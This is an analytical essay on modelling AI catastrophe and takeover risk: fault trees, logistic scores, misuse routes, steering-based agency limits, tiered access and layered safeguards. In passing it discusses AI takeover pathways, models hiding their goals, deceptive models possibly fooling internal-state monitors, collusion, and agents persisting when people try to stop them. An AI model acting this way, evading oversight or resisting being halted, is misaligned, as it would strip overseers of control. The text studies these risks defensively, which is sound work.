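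Nuclear engineers have a standard tool, the fault tree, for working out when removing one factor is enough to prevent a disaster. The tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur, while any one of those joined by an OR gate is enough. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, engineers can use the tree to find "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that lead to the disaster.

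A threshold rule corresponds to a single AND gate. Barrett and Baum (2016) put one near the top of the fault tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Their disaster is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself until it far surpasses humans. It requires six conditions:

- an AI can become superintelligent by improving itself;
- people build an AI that is able to start the process;
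- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

If any condition is false, this catastrophe can't happen. Containment includes designing an AI that only answers questions, so successfully limiting an AI in this way would prevent the catastrophe. But Barrett and Baum model only this route, and acknowledge that other kinds of AI could also do great harm.

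Adding misuse to the fault tree requires an OR gate. One cut set might then consist of a capable system, harmful goals in that system and weak safeguards, and another of a capable system, a harmful user and weak safeguards. Removing the system's goals breaks only the first, while removing its capability breaks both. Agency is necessary for catastrophe only if it belongs to every cut set, so a safety proposal that relies on removing agency has to defend the claim that it does.

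### A steep curve without a threshold

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a formula that could describe how the inputs combine within a route:

score = σ(*b*₀ + Σ *bᵢzᵢ* + Σ *bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ*), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*)).

Each *z* is an input, such as capability or autonomy, and each *b* is a weight. The first sum adds up the effect of each input by itself. The second adds the interaction terms, which multiply pairs of inputs. The logistic function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Its graph is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

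A version for the autonomous route with only two inputs, capability *C* and autonomy *A*, might be

score = σ(−6 + 2*C* + 2*A* + 6*C* × *A*).

The weights are invented for illustration. The table compares the score with the simple product *C* × *A* as capability and autonomy rise together.

| Capability and autonomy, each | Logistic score | Simple product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
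| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 |

When capability and autonomy both rise from 0.4 to 0.8, the logistic score rises about 24-fold, while the product quadruples. An assessor who saw only those two logistic scores might conclude that the system had crossed a threshold, but the curve has no jump. Most of the steepness comes from the interaction term. Without it, a system with full capability and full autonomy would score 0.12 instead of 0.98.

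The interaction matters less once the score is high, because the curve flattens. With capability at 1, raising autonomy from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.14 to the score, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.02.

Removing autonomy still greatly reduces the risk in this example. A system with both inputs at 0.9 scores 0.92, and cutting its autonomy to zero lowers the score to 0.015, about a sixtieth of the original.

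That remainder is not evidence of residual risk, because a logistic score is never zero. Even a system with no capability and no autonomy scores 0.002. This minimum depends on the constant, *b*₀. If it were 0 instead of −6, the same system would score 0.5. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a modeller who treats an outcome as impossible under certain conditions must justify that and represent it explicitly. For example, a modeller who thinks takeover requires goals could set the score to zero for any system that has none.

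Choosing between the product and the logistic curve can't settle whether a missing property eliminates the risk, because the product assumes that it does and the logistic curve assumes that it doesn't.

The model is also uncalibrated. Sienicki and Sienicki provide no scales for the inputs and no data for estimating the weights, and they don't treat a score as a probability. They leave open how to combine the four routes into one total. Assessors can use the model to list what they should examine, but not to measure how dangerous a system is.

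Jackson and colleagues find that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still mainly qualitative. The European Union's Code of Practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but doesn't define them, and researchers don't agree on which methods qualify. Fault trees work well for reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI because people use it for so many different tasks.

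### When people supply the agency

Suppose a country's security service has an AI that is very good at hacking, persuasion and analysis but makes no plans of its own and doesn't understand how power could be useful to it. Carlsmith's premises give no reason to expect this AI to seek power. But the service's officers tell it to break into foreign governments' networks, spread false stories and make other institutions dependent on services that only the officers can provide.

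The officers supply the strategic judgement, deciding when to act, when to hide and how to respond if someone fights back. They also protect the system from discovery and run more copies of it as their power grows. If they succeed, everyone else could lose control of the future as completely as if the AI had taken over for itself.

Instrumental convergence applies to people too, and in their case there is historical evidence, since people have often tried to seize power when they had the means.

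Stuxnet is a precedent of sorts, although it didn't involve AI. The United States developed the computer worm to sabotage the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. It was sophisticated and destructive, but people chose its target, gathered the intelligence and spent years planning the attack. Stuxnet had some autonomy, because it could spread and do its damage without an operator, but it couldn't form a strategy.

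Stuxnet shows only that a tool with no plans of its own can do serious damage if a government supplies the plan. It damaged equipment in one country's nuclear programme, which is far from a catastrophe for humanity, and it required the resources of a powerful state. An advanced AI could be much more dangerous because it would work in many fields at once and anyone with a copy could cheaply make more.

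One objection is that the officers and their AI together form a single system that is capable, general and agentic, so the threshold rule still holds if we apply it to that system instead of the AI alone. This is a reasonable way to count, and we used it in the earlier example when we treated a team of narrow agents as one general system.

But if we count this way, removing an AI's agency does almost nothing to reduce risk. The system from the beginning, with capability and generality of 0.9 and agency of 0.1, has a product of 0.081 by itself. Suppose its user has agency of 0.9, and that the pair is as agentic as its more agentic member. The pair's product is then 0.729, and it stays there even if engineers cut the AI's own agency to zero. People always have goals, so a developer who wants to make the pair safer has to reduce capability or generality, or keep the system away from dangerous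 users.

Whether the agency is in the AI or in the people directing it also affects which measures work. Police, courts and access controls already exist to stop people from carrying out harmful plans, whereas preventing an AI from acquiring bad goals is an unsolved technical problem. People who direct an AI have to communicate, move money and recruit helpers, which leaves evidence for investigators.

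People also have limited attention, so each can direct only so many AI systems. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 systems and one person can direct ten. The plot then needs 100 people. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only 13 per cent. If the systems can run without supervision, a single plotter may be able to direct them all, which raises that chance to 98 per cent.

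Autonomy therefore probably affects misuse, even though it doesn't appear in Sienicki and Sienicki's simplified function. The effect of reducing agency again depends on which part of it engineers remove. If they removed the AI's autonomy, the plotters would have to recruit more people. Removing only the AI's own goals wouldn't hinder the plotters and might even help them, because an AI without goals of its own has no reason to work against its users.

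A catastrophe directed by people could also come before one directed by an AI, since it doesn't require an AI that wants power or can plan a takeover. The point about planning was stronger when the best AI systems were chatbots. The leading agents of 2026 can already carry out long tasks by themselves, so the delay between the two dangers may be short.

### Adding up the routes

Take the invented figures from the discussion of Scientist AI, 4 per cent for the autonomous route and 2 per cent for misuse, but let "risk" include catastrophes that aren't AI takeovers. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

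1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.0592,

or 5.9 per cent. Now suppose every developer removes agency, and that this closes the autonomous route completely without affecting misuse. The total falls to 2 per cent. That is a reduction of about two thirds, which would be a remarkable achievement, but a single product would have predicted a fall to zero.

The benefit of removing agency depends on which route is more dangerous. If the autonomous route carried a 2 per cent risk and misuse a 4 per cent risk, removing agency would lower the total risk from 5.9 to 4 per cent, a reduction of only about a third.

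The next table compares some other changes, assuming that the risk from each route is proportional to capability and that only the autonomous route depends on agency.

| Change | Autonomous route | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 5.9% |
| Agency halved | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Capability halved | 2% | 1% | 3.0% |
| Agency removed | 0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Agency removed, capability tripled | 0% | 6% | 6.0% |

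Halving capability reduces risk more than halving agency because it lowers the risk from both routes. Removing agency reduces risk more than either. But a developer may take the absence of agency as permission to build a much more capable system. In the last row, a threefold increase in capability cancels the entire benefit of removing agency.

The assumption that the routes are independent is convenient but probably false. If misuse would cause a catastrophe only in worlds where misaligned AI would cause one anyway, the total risk before agency is removed is 4 per cent. If the two could never happen in the same world, it is 6 per cent. Removing agency lowers the total to 2 per cent in both cases, so it prevents between 2 and 4 percentage points of risk, depending on how much the routes overlap.

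Organizational failure and competitive deployment would add to the remaining risk. If each carried a 1 per cent risk and all four routes were independent, removing agency would lower the total from 7.8 to about 4 per cent. But competition often causes harm through the other routes, for example when a company under competitive pressure releases a system before anyone has tested its safeguards. Counting competition separately could then count the same catastrophe twice.

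### Whether misuse counts as takeover

Someone who believes that agency is necessary can reply that these examples don't fit the definition of takeover given at the start, which requires that it happen through an AI's own actions. If the security service's officers end up in charge, humans have used AI to take over. Bales sets aside cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power, while accepting that they deserve attention.

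This defence works, but mainly because it defines takeover as an AI seizing power through its own actions. An AI that doesn't act for any purpose can hardly do that, so takeover requires some degree of agency almost by definition. Removing agency could therefore prevent takeover in this sense while leaving other routes to harm open.

Studying one route at a time is reasonable. Bales asks what would happen to people if AI systems acquired great power, and a narrow definition suits that question. LawZero similarly excludes deliberate misuse from its safety case. But a developer's promise that a system can't take over is misleading if the public takes it to mean that the system can't cause a catastrophe. With the figures above, the developer could truthfully say that takeover risk had fallen from 4 per cent to zero, while the risk of catastrophe had fallen only from 5.9 per cent to 2 per cent.

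Many people are more afraid of human misuse of AI, which the narrow definition leaves out. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults which concerned them more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. These answers show what people fear, not which danger is greater. The question was also about harm in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of fraud or surveillance rather than a seizure of power.

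Still, the two kinds of takeover have much in common. In both, someone builds an AI that is far more capable than people, and its abilities overwhelm everyone who resists. The main difference is whether power ends up with the AI or with the small group that controls it. Bales treats humanity as disenfranchised when humans no longer shape civilization. A world shaped by one human dictator wouldn't strictly meet that definition, though the difference might matter little to the dictator's subjects.

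Human rule might not be easier to recover from than rule by AI. Societies have so far recovered from dictatorships because dictators die and their heirs quarrel, but past dictators also needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. A ruler with enough capable AI might not need them, and could make resistance much harder for generations.

Human takeover, the excluded outcome, might even be worse than AI takeover. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Today's models are already more patient, honest and selfless than most people, though training them to do economically valuable work as agents could make them less so. This comparison may overrate humans, because people who try to seize absolute power are unlikely to be a random sample. It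 may also overrate AI, because an AI that seized power would have shown that its good behaviour was unreliable. Either way, it would be hard to justify treating human takeover as a minor exception.

Even the narrow guarantee is less secure than it looks, because a human takeover can lead to an AI takeover. Suppose a small group seizes power with an AI that has no goals because its developer removed its agency. To keep power without relying on other people, the group may want AI that can govern, police and plan by itself, and may give it lasting goals. If the group later loses control of that AI, the result is an AI takeover by the strictest definition.

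## Limits on agency as one layer of protection

Removing an AI's agency leaves other routes to catastrophe open, and in practice engineers will probably only reduce it. Reducing it may still be worthwhile if other safeguards catch some of the remaining dangers. Boddy and Joseph (2025), two researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, propose such limits in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. They want to measure the agency of systems built on large language models (LLMs), reduce it where it is dangerous, and let regulators set the limits.

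### Agency sliders

Boddy and Joseph treat agency as separate from intelligence and give it three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps its preferences from one task to the next, such as favouring the same kind of solution whatever the task requires.
- **Independent operation** is how far it can get without human oversight, by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking.
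- **Goal persistence** is how steadily it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles, changing its strategy but not its aim.

Independent operation is roughly autonomy, and goal persistence is one part of goal-directedness.

Each dimension would have a slider that runs from −1 to 1. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, *h*, to the next. Engineers would put the model through tasks that bring out more or less of a trait, and look for a direction *v* in those numbers that goes with it. While the agent works, a program would replace *h* with

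*h* + *α* × *v*,

where *α* is how hard to push. A separate probe would read how much of the trait the model now shows, and a controller would adjust *α* until the reading matched the slider. If the slider for independence is at −0.5 and the reading on a new task is 0.3, the controller pushes until the reading falls to −0.5.

Boddy and Joseph expect this method to resist deception better than monitoring a model's answers does, because it works on the model's internal state. They adapt it from work by Chen and colleagues, who used similar probes to find and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

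The slider's values couldn't serve as the agency score in the multiplicative rule, because none of them means that agency is absent. Zero is the midpoint, and −1 is only the lowest setting.

With a standard measure of agency, regulators could require developers to test high-risk agents before release, as carmakers crash-test cars. They could also set a hard ceiling on agency to guard against catastrophe, with stricter limits for sensitive industries. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency, which would give developers a reason to design in less. Premiums can rise gradually with agency, but Boddy and Joseph don't propose the specific number that a ceiling would require.

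### What happened when someone turned agency up

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say their approach still needs validation. The closest test is in Yap's *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). Yap looked for directions that control five traits, including autonomy and persistence, in a version of the language model Qwen 3.5. The model attempted 50 scenarios under each of 36 conditions, or 1,800 runs in total. It could run code, search the web, use files or ask the user for help. The table shows the results as Yap steered the model more strongly along the autonomy direction.

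| Strength of push | Requests for help per scenario | Other tool calls per scenario | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At a strength of 2, the model almost stopped asking for help and did seven times as much by itself. This supports the basic idea, since the model's autonomy changed without retraining. But at a strength of 5, it stopped using tools altogether. Boddy and Joseph compare their sliders to a volume dial, but Yap's results are less orderly. A push of 2 along the direction for tool use made the model more likely to use no tools, while a push of 3 more than tripled its tool calls.

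The traits were also hard to separate. All five directions mainly affected whether the model acted or asked, and trying to increase persistence reduced the number of turns it took. This is a problem for one of Boddy and Joseph's examples, an agent in critical infrastructure with low independence but high persistence. High persistence is a questionable choice there anyway, because an agent that persists through obstacles might also persist when a person tries to stop it. But Yap's measures are crude. Yap counts a model as autonomous whenever it doesn't ask for help, even if it does nothing, so the traits may be more distinct than they appear.

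More worryingly, a probe can predict a trait without controlling it. Yap's probe for risk-taking predicted risk-taking as well as the tool-use probe predicted tool use, but pushing the model along it only made the model do less. A controller could therefore bring a reading to its target without producing the behaviour it is supposed to represent, and a regulator who saw only the reading would think the limit was working. Yap also tested only increases, on a single model, whereas regulators would mostly want decreases.

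Agency probably cannot be fully separated from capability. Lassiter and Bent note that most tests of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that success at goal-driven tasks depends partly on the capability of the underlying model. Boddy and Joseph define goal persistence to include finding a new strategy when the old one fails, and a more capable model will find better strategies at the same slider setting.

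### Access that narrows as systems improve

Regulators could limit who gets access to a system instead of changing the system itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access. Anyone could download a Tier 1 system, which is for learning and has deliberately limited capability. Tier 2 is for research and development, and its users would face identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organizations could use, and their use would be recorded.

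Toh and Jain rate a system's capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people will use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. Autonomy has five levels, from 0 for a system that only responds to prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Each rating points to a tier, and the system goes into the highest:

tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, stakes tier, purpose and safety tier).

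Toh and Jain's rule is the opposite of the minimum rule, under which one low score is enough to make a system safe. A frontier model that only answers questions might score Tier 3 on capability and Tier 1 on everything else. The minimum rule would put it in Tier 1, but Toh and Jain would put it in Tier 3. Their rule makes sense if people can supply the agency that a model lacks. Its drawback is that a developer of a frontier model can't reach a lower tier by limiting autonomy, though a good safety record can widen access within a tier.

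Toh and Jain also want an absolute cap on capability, above which nobody should build a system. They accept that weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless, so tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive but wouldn't end it. They also acknowledge that restricting access concentrates capability in fewer hands, which could make a human takeover easier.

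### The weaker claim

Neither proposal promises to prevent takeover. Let *P*₀ be the probability of takeover without a limit on some property, and *P*₁ the probability with it, if nothing else changes. The strong claim is that removing the property makes *P*₁ zero. The weaker claim is that removing or reducing it gives

0 < *P*₁ < *P*₀,

and that the limit works alongside other safeguards, which lower the probability further. On this view, a limit on agency is useful but doesn't prevent takeover by itself.

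Partly limiting a system's agency may not reduce risk. Under a strict threshold rule with a cutoff of 0.5, lowering agency from 0.9 to 0.6 has no effect because the system stays above the cutoff. But if nobody knows where the cutoff is, the same reduction might take the system below it, so it still lowers the probability of takeover.

Defence in depth is the engineering term for using several imperfect safeguards together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares it to fighting an infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which always works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It proposes working this out by multiplying the layers' chances of failure, provided they fail independently.

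Suppose an agency limit, a monitoring system and a set of access controls each fail 10 per cent of the time, and disaster requires all three to fail. If they are independent, the chance is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now add a 5 per cent chance of a common cause that defeats all three at once:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051, or about 5.1 per cent.

The common cause accounts for 98 per cent of the failures. Adding a fourth layer as good as the others would lower the total chance of failure only to 5.0 per cent, while halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 2.6 per cent.

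Gil explains in *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* that when the earthquake struck in 2011, the nuclear plant's reactors shut down automatically and the plant responded as designed to the loss of outside power. The tsunami then came over walls that were too low and flooded the diesel generators and some of the batteries meant to back them up, and three reactors melted down. The generators and batteries were separate safeguards against a power failure, but flooding was a common cause of failure for both.

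### Whether AI safeguards fail together

Safeguards that rely on AI may share many weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As AI advances, a model that supervises another could therefore become less independent of it.

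Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten safety techniques always fail in the same conditions, nine of them add no protection.

Dung and Mai then ask which of seven conditions could cause each of seven real techniques to fail. The table shows their answers for three of the techniques. Human feedback is the standard way of training chatbots to behave well, and representation engineering is the method used for the agency sliders.

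| Condition | Human feedback | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Unclear |
| Models learn early to hide their goals | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| AI systems collude | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Unclear |
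| Narrow bad training causes broad misbehaviour | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |

Both conditions that could defeat representation engineering could also defeat human feedback. So a slider on an ordinary chatbot would add protection against several problems but not against a model that has learned to hide its goals, which may be the problem that matters most for takeover. Dung and Mai, unlike Boddy and Joseph, think a deceptive model might be able to trick a method that works on its internal state.

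Scientist AI looks much more independent in the table, but it won't protect anyone if developers won't pay for it. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future, and suggest public funding. They call their analysis exploratory, and it does not address how likely each condition is.

Releasing a model's weights could defeat several layers at once. A company that hosts a model can monitor its users, withdraw access, update its safeguards or shut it down. Toh and Jain point out that the company loses all these powers over any copy that someone downloads. A limit on agency that the company applies while running the model would not work on that copy either. Theft of the weights would have the same effect, so safeguards that look separate may all depend on the company's computer security.

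High capability can also weaken several layers without defeating any of them outright. A more capable model may be easier to turn into an agent and harder to monitor, and more people will want access to it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that capability grows as expected, in which case each of the three layers fails 5 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent chance that it jumps, in which case each fails 30 per cent of the time. Each layer still fails 10 per cent of the time on average. But the chance that all three fail is

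0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.3³ = 0.0055, or 0.55 per cent.

That is more than five times the figure for independent layers, even though the failures are independent once the level of capability is known.

### When a safeguard encourages more risk

The weaker claim assumes nothing else changes, but people who feel safer often take more risks. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers became more aggressive after seatbelt laws, which partly offset the benefit. AI developers could similarly use a limit on agency to justify building a more capable system.

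Suppose a system has capability of 0.4, generality of 0.9 and agency of 0.6. Its developer halves the agency and doubles the capability.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Graded, with a fifth of the risk remaining at zero agency | 0.245 | 0.317 |

Under the multiplicative rule, the developer's trade of less agency for more capability doesn't improve safety. If some risk remains without agency, the trade makes things worse, because higher capability increases that remaining risk too. The trade helps only under the minimum rule, which assumes that capability doesn't matter once agency is the lowest score.

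Regulation can also backfire if it applies to the wrong companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general AI and others that adapt it for particular uses. If only the adapters must meet a weak safety standard, the builder can spend less on safety and leave the adapters to make up the difference. The finished product may then only just meet a standard it would have exceeded without the law. In one example, this made products less safe in two of three industries. Applying suitable standards to both kinds of company avoided the problem. Limits on agency for particular industries may therefore work better if the original developer must also meet a standard.

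Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safety measures in general might be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. If AI is certain to fail eventually, and a more powerful AI does more damage when it fails, then a measure that only delays the first failure makes that failure worse.

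The argument is valid, but it relies on the very strong assumption that failure is certain. If failure isn't certain, delay might give people time to make later systems safe enough that no disaster happens. A limit on agency also differs from chalk if it reduces the damage an AI does when other safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues concede a similar point about handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but also give her something to grab as she falls. Their argument works best against a weak limit that leads a developer to keep increasing capability, and much less well against a hard ceiling on capability, which stops that increase.

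### When reduction is enough

Whether a reduced risk is acceptable depends on how long it lasts. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year sounds small, but over 50 years it becomes

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049, or about 4.9 per cent.

| Risk per year | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.01%, constant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1%, halving every 10 years | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

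Reduction is therefore much more useful as a temporary measure. The total never exceeds about 2 per cent in the last row, where people keep making AI safer, but in the first row, where they never do, disaster becomes more likely than not after about 700 years. A limit on agency could be enough for a decade while researchers learn to control more agentic systems, but still be inadequate as a permanent solution.

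METR attributes today's low risk mainly to limited capability, and that protection is weakening. As capability grows, an agency limit that is adequate now would have to become stricter to keep the risk constant.

For comparison, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. An annual takeover risk of 0.1 per cent would be ten times the first figure and a thousand times the second, and the outcome would be far worse.

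### Whether irreversible outcomes demand prevention

Some people think reducing the risk isn't enough when humanity couldn't undo the disaster. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and engineers fix the other planes. Safeguards usually improve this way, but nobody could do the same after permanently losing control of AI. Boddy and Joseph cite the view that even a small chance of catastrophe from runaway agents is intolerable, and offer it as a reason for hard ceilings.

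Others reply that safeguards in every field only reduce risk. Aviation is a model of safety, but its standard still allows a one-in-a-billion chance of the worst failures per flight-hour. Cappelen and colleagues point out that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Even a ban on dangerous AI would only make it less likely that someone builds it. Dung and Mai conclude that no single technique guarantees enough safety, and that very high safety will usually require several.

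The second group is right that the risk can't be reduced to zero. But irreversibility still justifies a much stricter limit than people accept for ordinary accidents, applied to the total risk over time. It also affects who should have to provide evidence. If nobody can show that the remaining risk is low enough, those who demand prevention would wait, but those who accept reduction might go ahead with the best safeguards available.

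Showing that the risk is low enough would be hard at present. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US regulator of medical devices considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm a patient, and how many patients are exposed. Clinical trials help estimate these, but nobody can run a comparable trial for AI takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI companies' safety frameworks typically don't set explicit numerical limits on risk, so there would usually be no limit to compare even a good estimate with.

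The protection that layers provide may depend less on their number than on what they share. Suppose AI systems make five serious attempts at takeover over 50 years, and only the three layers from the earlier example protect against them. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.5 per cent. If each attempt also has a separate 5 per cent chance of coinciding with a common cause that defeats all three layers, the chance of at least one success rises to 23 per cent. If there is instead a single 5 per cent chance of a lasting flaw that would defeat the layers every time, it is 5.5 per cent. Anyone who relies on reduction should therefore look for shared causes of failure before adding more layers.
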